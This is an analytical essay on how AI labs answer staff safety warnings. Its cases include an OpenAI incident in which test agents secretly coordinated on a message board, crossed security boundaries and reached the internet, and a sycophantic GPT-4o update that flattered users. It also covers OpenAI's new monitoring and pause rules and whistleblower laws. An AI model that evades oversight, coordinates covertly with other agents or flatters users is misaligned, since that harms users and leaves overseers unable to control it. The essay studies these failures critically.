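*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising them. He also said that the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. None of this disputes what the employees said about the emails. But Pusateri's statement that OpenAI acts immediately on reports of flaws in its systems conflicts with the account of independent security researchers,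 who told the Times that the company had at first disregarded theirs.

### No owner, misjudged severity or release pressure

Perhaps nobody was responsible for the problem. That would fit what happened between May and July, when one group of staff knew about the message board but the people running the incident response did not. OpenAI says that this kind of agent behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A researcher could easily see agents swapping notes as a security matter, while a security engineer sees it as a quirk of training.

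OpenAI did have people in charge of security. On June 27, on-call staff took the alert and investigated it, and on July 5 responders opened an incident and repaired the service within hours. Employees also told the Times, according to 杨, that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily decisions about security. But OpenAI seems to have lacked someone whose job was to connect a training team's odd observation with a security alert a month later.

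Misjudged severity is the explanation that best fits June 27 and July 5. On both days, people looked at real evidence and underestimated the danger. In The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, Brockman accepts much the same explanation. It suits the company, because an honest mistake about a new kind of behaviour sounds better than a decision to take a known risk. Still, the responders' actions support it. They spent July 5 and 6 closing one route and then turned the tests back on, which they would hardly have done if they had understood that agents were cooperating.

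These two explanations probably reinforced each other. Someone who thinks a message board is a curiosity has no reason to tell a senior colleague about it, and a senior colleague who has never heard of it will take the next alert less seriously. If three groups each see one signal and give it a 5% chance of being serious, each may decide not to act, although a person who had seen all three signals would put the chance far higher.

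The emails are the strongest evidence of release pressure, but other staff describe it too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who say staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working.

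Those warnings were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets and had little to do with agents getting out. They show what staff thought of management's priorities, but not why anyone let a particular test continue. The same is true of the criticism from David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and who resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that working by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". A company used to working that way might well let a puzzling test run and repair whatever broke, but Robinson was describing the company's general culture, and he wrote after the break-in.

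The release schedule is also hard to blame. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so no launch depended on finishing its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, but Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. In the published evidence, nobody on call on June 27 cited a deadline.

Release pressure could have had an effect earlier, because engineers hurrying to release one model have less time to build monitoring for the others. The research prototype ran in an environment with little monitoring, whatever OpenAI planned to do with it. After the incident OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that the looser controls had let research move faster. Release pressure is therefore a plausible reason why the tests had so little monitoring, but a weak explanation for the decisions on June 27 and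 July 7. Misjudged severity is the best-supported explanation for those decisions, and the lack of an owner best explains why the May sighting never helped anyone.

Hindsight affects all three explanations. OpenAI ran many tests in the same months, and its staff presumably saw other strange behaviour that led to nothing. Hindsight affects the May sighting and the emails least, because agents had reached the internet, monitoring of the tests was thin, and neither claim depended on guessing what would happen next.

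The May team's messages, the June 27 ticket, the approval to resume testing and a count of similar alerts would settle much of this. Staff may hesitate to supply them, particularly since OpenAI fired three safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust", as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported. But Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so some of this evidence may still become public.

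## Other alarms at AI labs, founded, disputed and unfounded

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring made a factual claim that the company later largely confirmed. Many alarms are harder to judge because they are vague, depend on values or are wrong. Public cases include all three kinds.

### Testers who thought a model felt off

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong, and the next day they began restoring the previous version.

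OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a warning before the launch of a model update. Experienced model designers talk to each new version in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. Nobody named sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

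The testers' warning about GPT-4o was only partly an alarm, because OpenAI had asked them what they thought. Their warning that the model seemed "slightly off" reached the people deciding on the launch, but it stalled at assessment because nobody turned it into something they could check. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no pre-launch test measured it. Staff could have improvised a test in an afternoon by asking the model to judge the same essays twice, once as a stranger's work and once as the user's own.

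The user trial could not settle the matter, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thinks helped cause the problem, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

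The testers may have seemed less credible at the time than they do in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say how many of them felt off to someone. If testers had complained about all five, a launch manager would have had some reason to discount their complaints.

OpenAI describes its choice as either launching the update or withholding it based only on testers' impressions. It could also have waited two days to find out what the testers had noticed. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative. This gives testers' impressions more weight, but someone still has to ask the testers to explain them.

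### A debate about calling the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated in June 2025 what to do about the attacker's ChatGPT account, after software flagged conversations about gun violence. Some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

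OpenAI later said that it refers users to the police when it sees a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that standard. It also said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress a police visit can cause. If the leaders explained this to the employees in June, they gave reasons for refusing.

The killings don't prove that the employees were right given what they knew at the time. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 equally disturbing accounts a year, and one belongs to a future attacker. Referring them all would send the police after 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. If reviewers could narrow these to 20 accounts, including the attacker's, referring those 20 would be much easier to defend. Outsiders can't tell which situation OpenAI was in without seeing the conversations and knowing how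 many similar accounts there were.

The weak point in the standard seems to be the word "imminent", because it excludes an attack planned months ahead, however credible the plan. OpenAI also didn't know that police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken away guns, which they later returned. A tip that looked inconclusive to OpenAI might have meant more to the police, which is a reason to refer cases at a lower probability.

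OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The leaders may have applied the old rule correctly, in which case the rule was the problem. Staff who object to a decision are sometimes objecting to the rule behind it, and citing the rule then does not address their objection.

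### An engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included checking whether LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, used discriminatory language. Nobody had asked him to look into sentience. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which included conversations in which the chatbot described itself as a person who feared being switched off. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, examined the claim and rejected it. Google said a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him the evidence did not support them.

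Lemoine then took the matter outside the company, including to The Washington Post. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had spent many months trying to clarify that with him.

Just before he lost access to his account, Lemoine emailed a mailing list of about 200 colleagues with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient". The Post reported that nobody replied. Google had already answered him, and his colleagues may have known that, so their silence may not have been the bystander effect.

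His evidence was weak because of how he obtained it. In one conversation he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A model trained on human conversation will tend to go along with such a question. If a sentient model and a non-sentient one would both say yes 95% of the time, a yes doesn't change the probability that the model is sentient. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI's mistakes, illustrated this by asking a similar model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel. It replied that being a squirrel was very exciting.

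Lemoine pointed out that science has no accepted definition of sentience, and said that his belief rested on his religious convictions. The lack of a definition makes it hard to prove that LaMDA was not sentient, but it does not support the claim that it was. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues checked AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, and found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems. Whether an AI system could be sentient remains an open question, and the transcripts did little to answer it.

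### Answering a claim that is wrong

Google published its conclusion about LaMDA but little of its reasoning. A useful reply to Lemoine would have explained, and preferably demonstrated, why his evidence did not show what he thought it did. For example, the reviewers could have put his questions to LaMDA again, reworded to assume that it had no feelings. If the answers matched the new assumption, the reviewers could have told him that the answers depended on how the questions were worded, and that they would look again if he found answers that stayed the same under any wording.

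When reviewers state what evidence would change their minds, the sender can look for it instead of repeating the claim. The owner can also reasonably decline, after one full answer, to reopen the matter until new evidence arrives, so that a persistent sender doesn't use up the time that other alarms need.

An answer may never convince the sender, and evidently none convinced Lemoine, but colleagues need it too. The lab could have posted two sentences and a link to the mailing list, telling 200 people that somebody had checked the claim and how. If the sender later talks to a reporter, the lab can also publish the written explanation it gave before there was any publicity to manage.

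A mistaken claim can point to a real gap. Google could have told Lemoine that his transcripts proved nothing but that he was right about the lack of an agreed test. If the sender has broken a rule, the lab does better to answer the claim first and have someone else handle the discipline. Otherwise colleagues can't tell whether the lab punished the sender for breaking the rule or for the belief.

### An objection of principle

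In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner describes a moral objection that no experiment could settle. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought it would be wrong to sell AI to the US military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

One part of the complaint was factual. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed. Hassabis may have meant some broader commitment, but Turner was right that the text of the principles had changed.

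In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says legal experts praised, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis directed it to senior policy staff, who never replied, though fairly junior staff gave it a first review. A few weeks later Google signed a deal that reportedly had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner learned of it in a group chat on Signal, and left the company in June.

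Turner is the only source for these exchanges, and his two accounts differ slightly. On his blog, turntrout, he writes that the policy staff let the proposal "wilt unattended" and doesn't mention the junior review. Google may have had a good reason to turn the proposal down, such as knowing that the Pentagon would never sign it, but it could have said so in a short email.

Hassabis responded and sent the proposal to people with relevant expertise. But escalation only helps if the recipients have to reply by a set date, and the only deadline here was the signing of the contract.

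Whether Google should sell AI to the military is a question of values, so "well-founded" doesn't quite describe Turner's objection. But parts of it could still be checked. A lawyer could say whether the proposed wording would bind the Pentagon, and a negotiator could say whether anyone had tried to negotiate it. Someone with the authority to choose could then have told Turner which trade-off Google had made.

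### Whether petitions get answers

Turner also organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to fight for restrictions. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed it. Dean agreed, at Turner's request, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. But he did not champion the 25-page proposal, and Turner guesses he never threatened to resign over the contract.

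Earlier petitions had mixed results:

| Petition | Signatures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-imagery contract, 2018 | About 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons |
| OpenAI staff demanding Altman's return, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Altman returned within days |
| Google DeepMind staff against military contracts, 2024 | Nearly 200 | Leaders restated existing policy, and some signatories said they had no meaningful response |
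| Google DeepMind staff to Jeff Dean, 2026 | More than 250 | Google signed the Pentagon deal |

The two petitions that succeeded had far more signatures than the other two, and in both cases staff were resigning or threatening to. They may have worked because the company could not risk losing so many people, largely regardless of how good the argument was. Four petitions are also too few for a fair comparison, and those that stop at 30 signatures rarely become known.

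Another petition followed the Hugging Face break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a July letter calling for slower development. By late October OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, but it had also faced months of security incidents and political pressure, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed to the pause.

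A petition suits Turner's kind of objection better than Marta's. If 250 people think a contract is wrong, an executive learns something about the staff from the number alone. But 250 signatures on a statement that test questions got into the training data add no evidence about the filter if none of the signers has looked at its settings.

Signing can also replace following up. Each of the 250 signers can reasonably leave it to the organiser to ask Dean for a reply, so a petition needs someone responsible for it among the senders as well as the recipients.

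### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

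OpenAI's inquiry reportedly started with a leak. On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique said to make the reasoning of Astra, a new OpenAI model, harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs, partly in disappearing messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who wrote about the break-in.

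According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons.

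The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of the leak and say the article damaged their own work on keeping models' reasoning readable. They gave separate explanations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
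- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He was working on an agreement between companies, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

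Both accounts could be partly true. Balesni might have shared a document that he thought was safe to share but the security team thought revealed too much. The company might also have found real violations that it would have overlooked in a less outspoken employee. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things without campaigning on safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives requested answers by November 13 on what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

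The disappearing messages prove little, because people use them out of habit or for privacy as well as to hide leaks. But they also remove the record that could have cleared the three or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

The safety concern was hardly in dispute. In the letter, the three warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and quoted similar public statements by "Jakub", apparently OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models and protect open discussion with outside researchers. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

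### Why a disputed dismissal affects other staff

Most people at OpenAI can't see the evidence. They know that three colleagues who cared publicly about safety are gone, that the company accuses them of something unspecified and that they deny it. Suppose an engineer had thought there was a 20% chance that her employer punishes people who press safety concerns. If it does, she would expect to see an episode like this in 30% of years. If it doesn't, she would still expect one in 5% of years, because outspoken people sometimes break rules too. Having seen one, she should raise her estimate to 60%:

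(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.60

These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same whether or not OpenAI is telling the truth. If it is, the engineer's conclusion is sensible but wrong, and she may keep her next concern to herself.

She also has to guess which conduct is dangerous. A published rule such as "never discuss model designs with outsiders on a personal phone" would let her avoid that and keep talking to METR. Without one, she may avoid outside researchers altogether and perhaps also avoid asking awkward questions inside the company. Korbak and colleagues complained of this and asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

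OpenAI needs secrecy. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal. If a lab could never dismiss an outspoken safety researcher, that person could leak without fear of losing their job. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in public. It could still give the people it dismisses a written explanation, and let someone independent see the evidence and tell staff whether the conduct broke a written rule that the company applies to everyone.

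Earlier disputes over dismissals at OpenAI make later ones look worse. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. He later said his memo to board members about weak security had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* mentions a safety executive who lost her job after opposing the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

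Part of this apparent pattern would appear even at a company that never retaliated, because raising concerns is part of safety staff's job. If 80% of them have objected to something, about 80% of those the company dismisses for unrelated reasons will also have objected to something. Comparing these dismissals with those of equally senior staff on other teams would be more informative.

The claim that the dismissals have silenced people comes mainly from the three, who no longer work there. It is plausible, since fear of a bad reputation already keeps many employees quiet, but nobody has measured the effect.

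### How the replies compare

| Alarm | What the senders got | Was it well-founded? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testers | A launch, with no check of what they had noticed | Yes, but vague |
| Tumbler Ridge debate | A refusal based on the referral rule | Unclear without the conversations |
| Lemoine | A review and a refusal, then dismissal for breaking confidentiality | No |
| Turner | A handover to policy staff, then silence | Mostly a question of values |
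| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Agreement on the recommendations, after dismissal | Largely, since OpenAI agreed with the concern |

All five reached someone with power, so group size explains little here. A smaller chat would not have helped Turner, who wrote directly to the chief executive. Most of the problems came later, when someone had to test the claim or explain the decision.

Of the five cases, Lemoine's had the weakest evidence but got perhaps the most thorough review. His claim was specific and startling, and it needed a yes-or-no answer. The testers' remark was mild enough that a manager could weigh it against some good numbers and move on. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but a lab could guard against overlooking vague alarms by requiring someone to restate each one as a question with a checkable answer before anyone decides how serious it is.

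### Which alarms reach the press

Each of these cases became public for a reason other than the merit of the warning. OpenAI wrote about its testers after users had complained about the model. Reporters learned of the debate about contacting the police after a massacre. Lemoine went to a newspaper, Turner resigned, and OpenAI dismissed the other three. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had never hurt anyone, the debate about the attacker's messages would have stayed inside the company, as debates about other accounts presumably have.

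Suppose a lab's staff raise 200 alarms in a year, 30 of them well-founded, and the lab answers 24 of those 30. Reporters learn of roughly a third of the six well-founded alarms that went unanswered, and about one in a hundred of the other 194. That makes about four stories, half of them about well-founded alarms that went unanswered, which were only 3% of all the alarms. Someone reading those stories would think the lab ignored half of its warnings, when it had answered four-fifths of the well-founded ones.

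False alarms that were dropped are also missing. An engineer who posts a worry, hears nothing and realises a week later that she misread a chart has no reason to tell anybody. Without such cases, managers who doubt a warning look more foolish than they are. The quiet successes would strengthen the case for answering alarms by showing that it can work, and they would also show what labs have to give up to do it.

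Companies also choose what to disclose. According to the House Democrats whose letter Constantin describes, OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Congress did not mention the two employees who had emailed executives about monitoring. Press cases can therefore show that a type of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how common it is.

### Asking the staff

There seems to be no published survey of whether staff across the major AI labs trust their internal channels. Such a survey could reach employees who never contact a reporter. Petitions are a poor substitute. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on slowing development. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or not seen it, and those who did may want slower development and still trust the company's hotline.

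English hospitals ask staff whether they feel safe to speak up and whether they think their organisation would act, and labs could copy both questions. It would also help to ask whether staff had a safety concern in the past year, whether they told anyone, whether someone with authority over the matter replied, and whether the reply addressed what they had said. Mood affects people's memories of these events less than it affects their sense of trust, although the answers still wouldn't show whether the concerns were right.

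An outside body would have to run the survey, since employees who suspect that their company searches for leakers may not believe its promise of anonymity. The survey should also include people who left in the past year, because otherwise trust will appear to rise if the most worried staff resign.

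## Company policies and laws that require an answer

The largest AI labs now have written policies for raising concerns, and several laws protect staff who do so. Far fewer of these policies and laws require anyone to reply. Staff who raise a concern need to know what the recipient must do, by when, and who would notice if the recipient did nothing.

### OpenAI's rules after the break-in

The strictest rule in the action plan from OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in covers software that reads models' reasoning and actions and flags signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most severe flags, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The paged teams can end the experiment at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause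 the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

On-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. Missing the deadline stops the activity. OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically if nobody responds to the page, for example because the engineer slept through it.

The rule's burden depends on how fast staff can clear false flags. Suppose the software pages them 20 times a month. If they clear 15 flags in time and each of the other five leads to a four-hour pause, the lab loses 20 hours of testing. If they clear only five in time, it loses 60 hours, and tired engineers will be tempted to call a flag false on weak evidence.

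The rest of the plan is mostly unfinished. OpenAI is developing severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with the required response to each. Its examples include attempts to get past a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which happened before the break-in. OpenAI also says it will specify which teams must join a response, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Naming who approves restarts would fill a gap, since OpenAI has not said who approved the one on July 7.

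The plan commits OpenAI to much less when an employee notices a problem. OpenAI says only that its protocol will ensure such behaviour is "triaged and escalated appropriately", whether software or an employee detects it. The plan sets no deadline for dealing with an employee's report and no default action if nobody does, although OpenAI may have added them to the protocol since.

The same behaviour could therefore be treated very differently depending on whether software or an employee spots it. If software flags an agent for breaking out of its test environment, a team has half an hour to clear the flag or pause the test, but an engineer who sees the agent do it is promised only that her report will be handled appropriately. Yet it was an internal team that saw agents using the message board in May. OpenAI could fix this by letting any employee who sees one of the listed behaviours send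 the same page as the software. That still wouldn't help Marta, because she is reporting a fault in a test, not something a model did.

### What the labs' own policies require

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns sets deadlines for responding to some reports but not others. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring exceptional circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. The section on AI safety concerns has neither deadline. Compliance tells people who report anonymously once its review has ended, but the policy doesn't say how soon that must happen.

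Marta's wording could determine how quickly she gets an answer. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so the deadlines apply if she writes that somebody deliberately trained the model on the test. They don't apply if she writes, more accurately, that the test may be worthless and she doesn't know why. A lab would do better to answer the careful report at least as quickly as the accusation.

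The review also checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, not whether the concern is correct. Under a narrow reading, Compliance could close Marta's case after confirming that the launch manager is in charge of the launch. Under a broader reading, a manager who doesn't know whether the model has seen the test answers doesn't have enough information, so somebody has to check the filter's settings.

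Other labs publish less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) discusses a published policy that covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. Anthropic hasn't published its broader internal policy. For the other labs, the main sources are company answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table draws on the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and, for Google DeepMind and xAI, on the earlier answers in its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

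| Company | Safety concerns in scope | Anonymous reports | Deadline for replying to a safety concern | Route past management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any good-faith concern about harm | Yes, with two-way contact | None in the policy | Compliance may go to a board committee |
| Anthropic | Breaches of its framework; wider concerns by its own account | Yes, with two-way contact | Raters found none | Raters found no separate channel |
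| Google DeepMind | Wider concerns, by its own account | Yes | Apparently 7, 30 and 90 days, by its own account | Raters gave full marks |
| Meta | Wider concerns, by its own account | Yes | Raters found none | Planned AI-risk reports go to the chief AI officer and a risk director |
| xAI | Breaches of law only | Yes, with no stated technical protection | None | Regulators, but no board channel listed |

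Google DeepMind appears to have described the most demanding policy. The company would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and give an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the sender could escalate the report inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed. But the policy isn't public, and the institute gave the company zero out of ten for acknowledgement and two out of ten for feedback.

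Meta was still developing its procedure for catastrophic risks when it answered. Sending every report to the chief AI officer gets it to someone powerful, but that person presumably also wants the models released.

### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10. It takes most of them from international standards, including the EU's whistleblower directive, and adds some specific to AI. A company gets zero on any item for which the institute has no information, so a good but secret procedure scores the same as none. A separate panel of seven experts uses these scores, along with other evidence, to give letter grades for governance.

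The July 2026 averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. These averages barely measure whether anyone replies. According to the published item scores, the total is the average of five group averages, and the two items on reply deadlines are in a group of five, so each counts for 4% of the total. A company could refuse to set any deadline and still score 9.2, and Anthropic came first despite scoring zero on both items.

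Some of the institute's scores also don't match OpenAI's policy well. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Those marks are fair for misconduct but not for safety concerns, because the policy sets the deadlines only for misconduct reports. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although the policy says Compliance can communicate with anonymous senders through the hotline. Rescoring these three items for safety concerns would lower OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 4.8. AIWI also credited OpenAI with the new deadlines without noting that they are limited to misconduct.

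The ratings are still useful for finding gaps that several companies share. None of the nine companies in the index scored above zero for measuring whether its system works, such as by tracking how quickly it investigates and whether senders are satisfied. Only Google got any points for letting a sender appeal.

### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, creates a duty to respond. Under its section on employees, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a large developer must give certain staff a way to report anonymously, then update the sender every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

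The section requires monthly updates but sets no final deadline, so a company could write "we are still investigating" every month and never answer the warning. If Marta used the anonymous process eight days before the launch, her first update might arrive three weeks after the launch. The quarterly reports offer some protection, because a director who reads the same reply twice can ask why the investigation is taking so long. Employees can also sue over violations.

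Protection against retaliation is stronger. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the section protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. An outside research group such as METR is not on that list, so the section may not protect the conversations at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

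Marta manages file storage, so the law might not protect her. It shields employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and a California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The narrower definition excludes many people who come across a risk by accident, though California's general whistleblower law still covers any employee who reports a violation. A lab can also open its own reporting channel to everyone. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous line.

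The same AIWI review found that OpenAI's policy did not commit to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do both anyway, but an employee who reads the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

Other states have copied California's law. Illinois passed a similar one, SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California already requires the monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an advance. Illinois differs in requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. If the auditors examine the reporting process, someone outside the company will check whether the updates went out. Connecticut requires anonymous reporting channels by January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while New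 York's law on frontier AI has no whistleblower provisions.

### The European deadlines

The EU's whistleblower directive comes closer to requiring an answer. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and put an impartial person or department in charge of following up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the sender feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Because the feedback has to include reasons, a reply of "We are still investigating" meets the directive's requirement less easily than it meets California's.

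The directive also lets workers report a breach directly to a public authority. If the authority doesn't act in time, the directive can protect workers who then go to the press. It requires member states to penalise employers who obstruct reports or retaliate. It doesn't list late replies among the offences, though national laws can be stricter.

From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. A lab that knowingly relied on a contaminated biosecurity test might be breaking these requirements. If Marta works in an EU country and reasonably believes her lab is breaking them, she could use its formal channel and the directive's deadlines would apply. The deadlines probably would not apply if she works in San Francisco.

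Even then, the law moves far too slowly for her. Here is what each rule would guarantee if she reported through the right channel eight days before launch:

| Rule | First reply | News of what the lab is doing | Guaranteed before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy, misconduct | Aim of 2 business days | Usually within 30 days | At most an acknowledgement |
| OpenAI's policy, safety concern | No deadline | No deadline | Nothing |
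| SB 53 | No separate acknowledgement | Every month | Nothing |
| EU directive | 7 days | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement | An acknowledgement |

Legislators designed these deadlines for investigations of wrongdoing, which involve interviews and documents and can reasonably take weeks, but checking a filter setting takes an hour. A lab that uses the legal deadline as its target for every warning will comply with the law and still launch before it answers.

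### Alarms that the rules miss

Many warnings fall outside all of these laws. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

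SB 53 partly addresses this by covering specific and substantial dangers as well as violations. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could meet that definition. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off would not have been entitled to a monthly update, and neither would Alex Turner, who objected to a military contract on principle.

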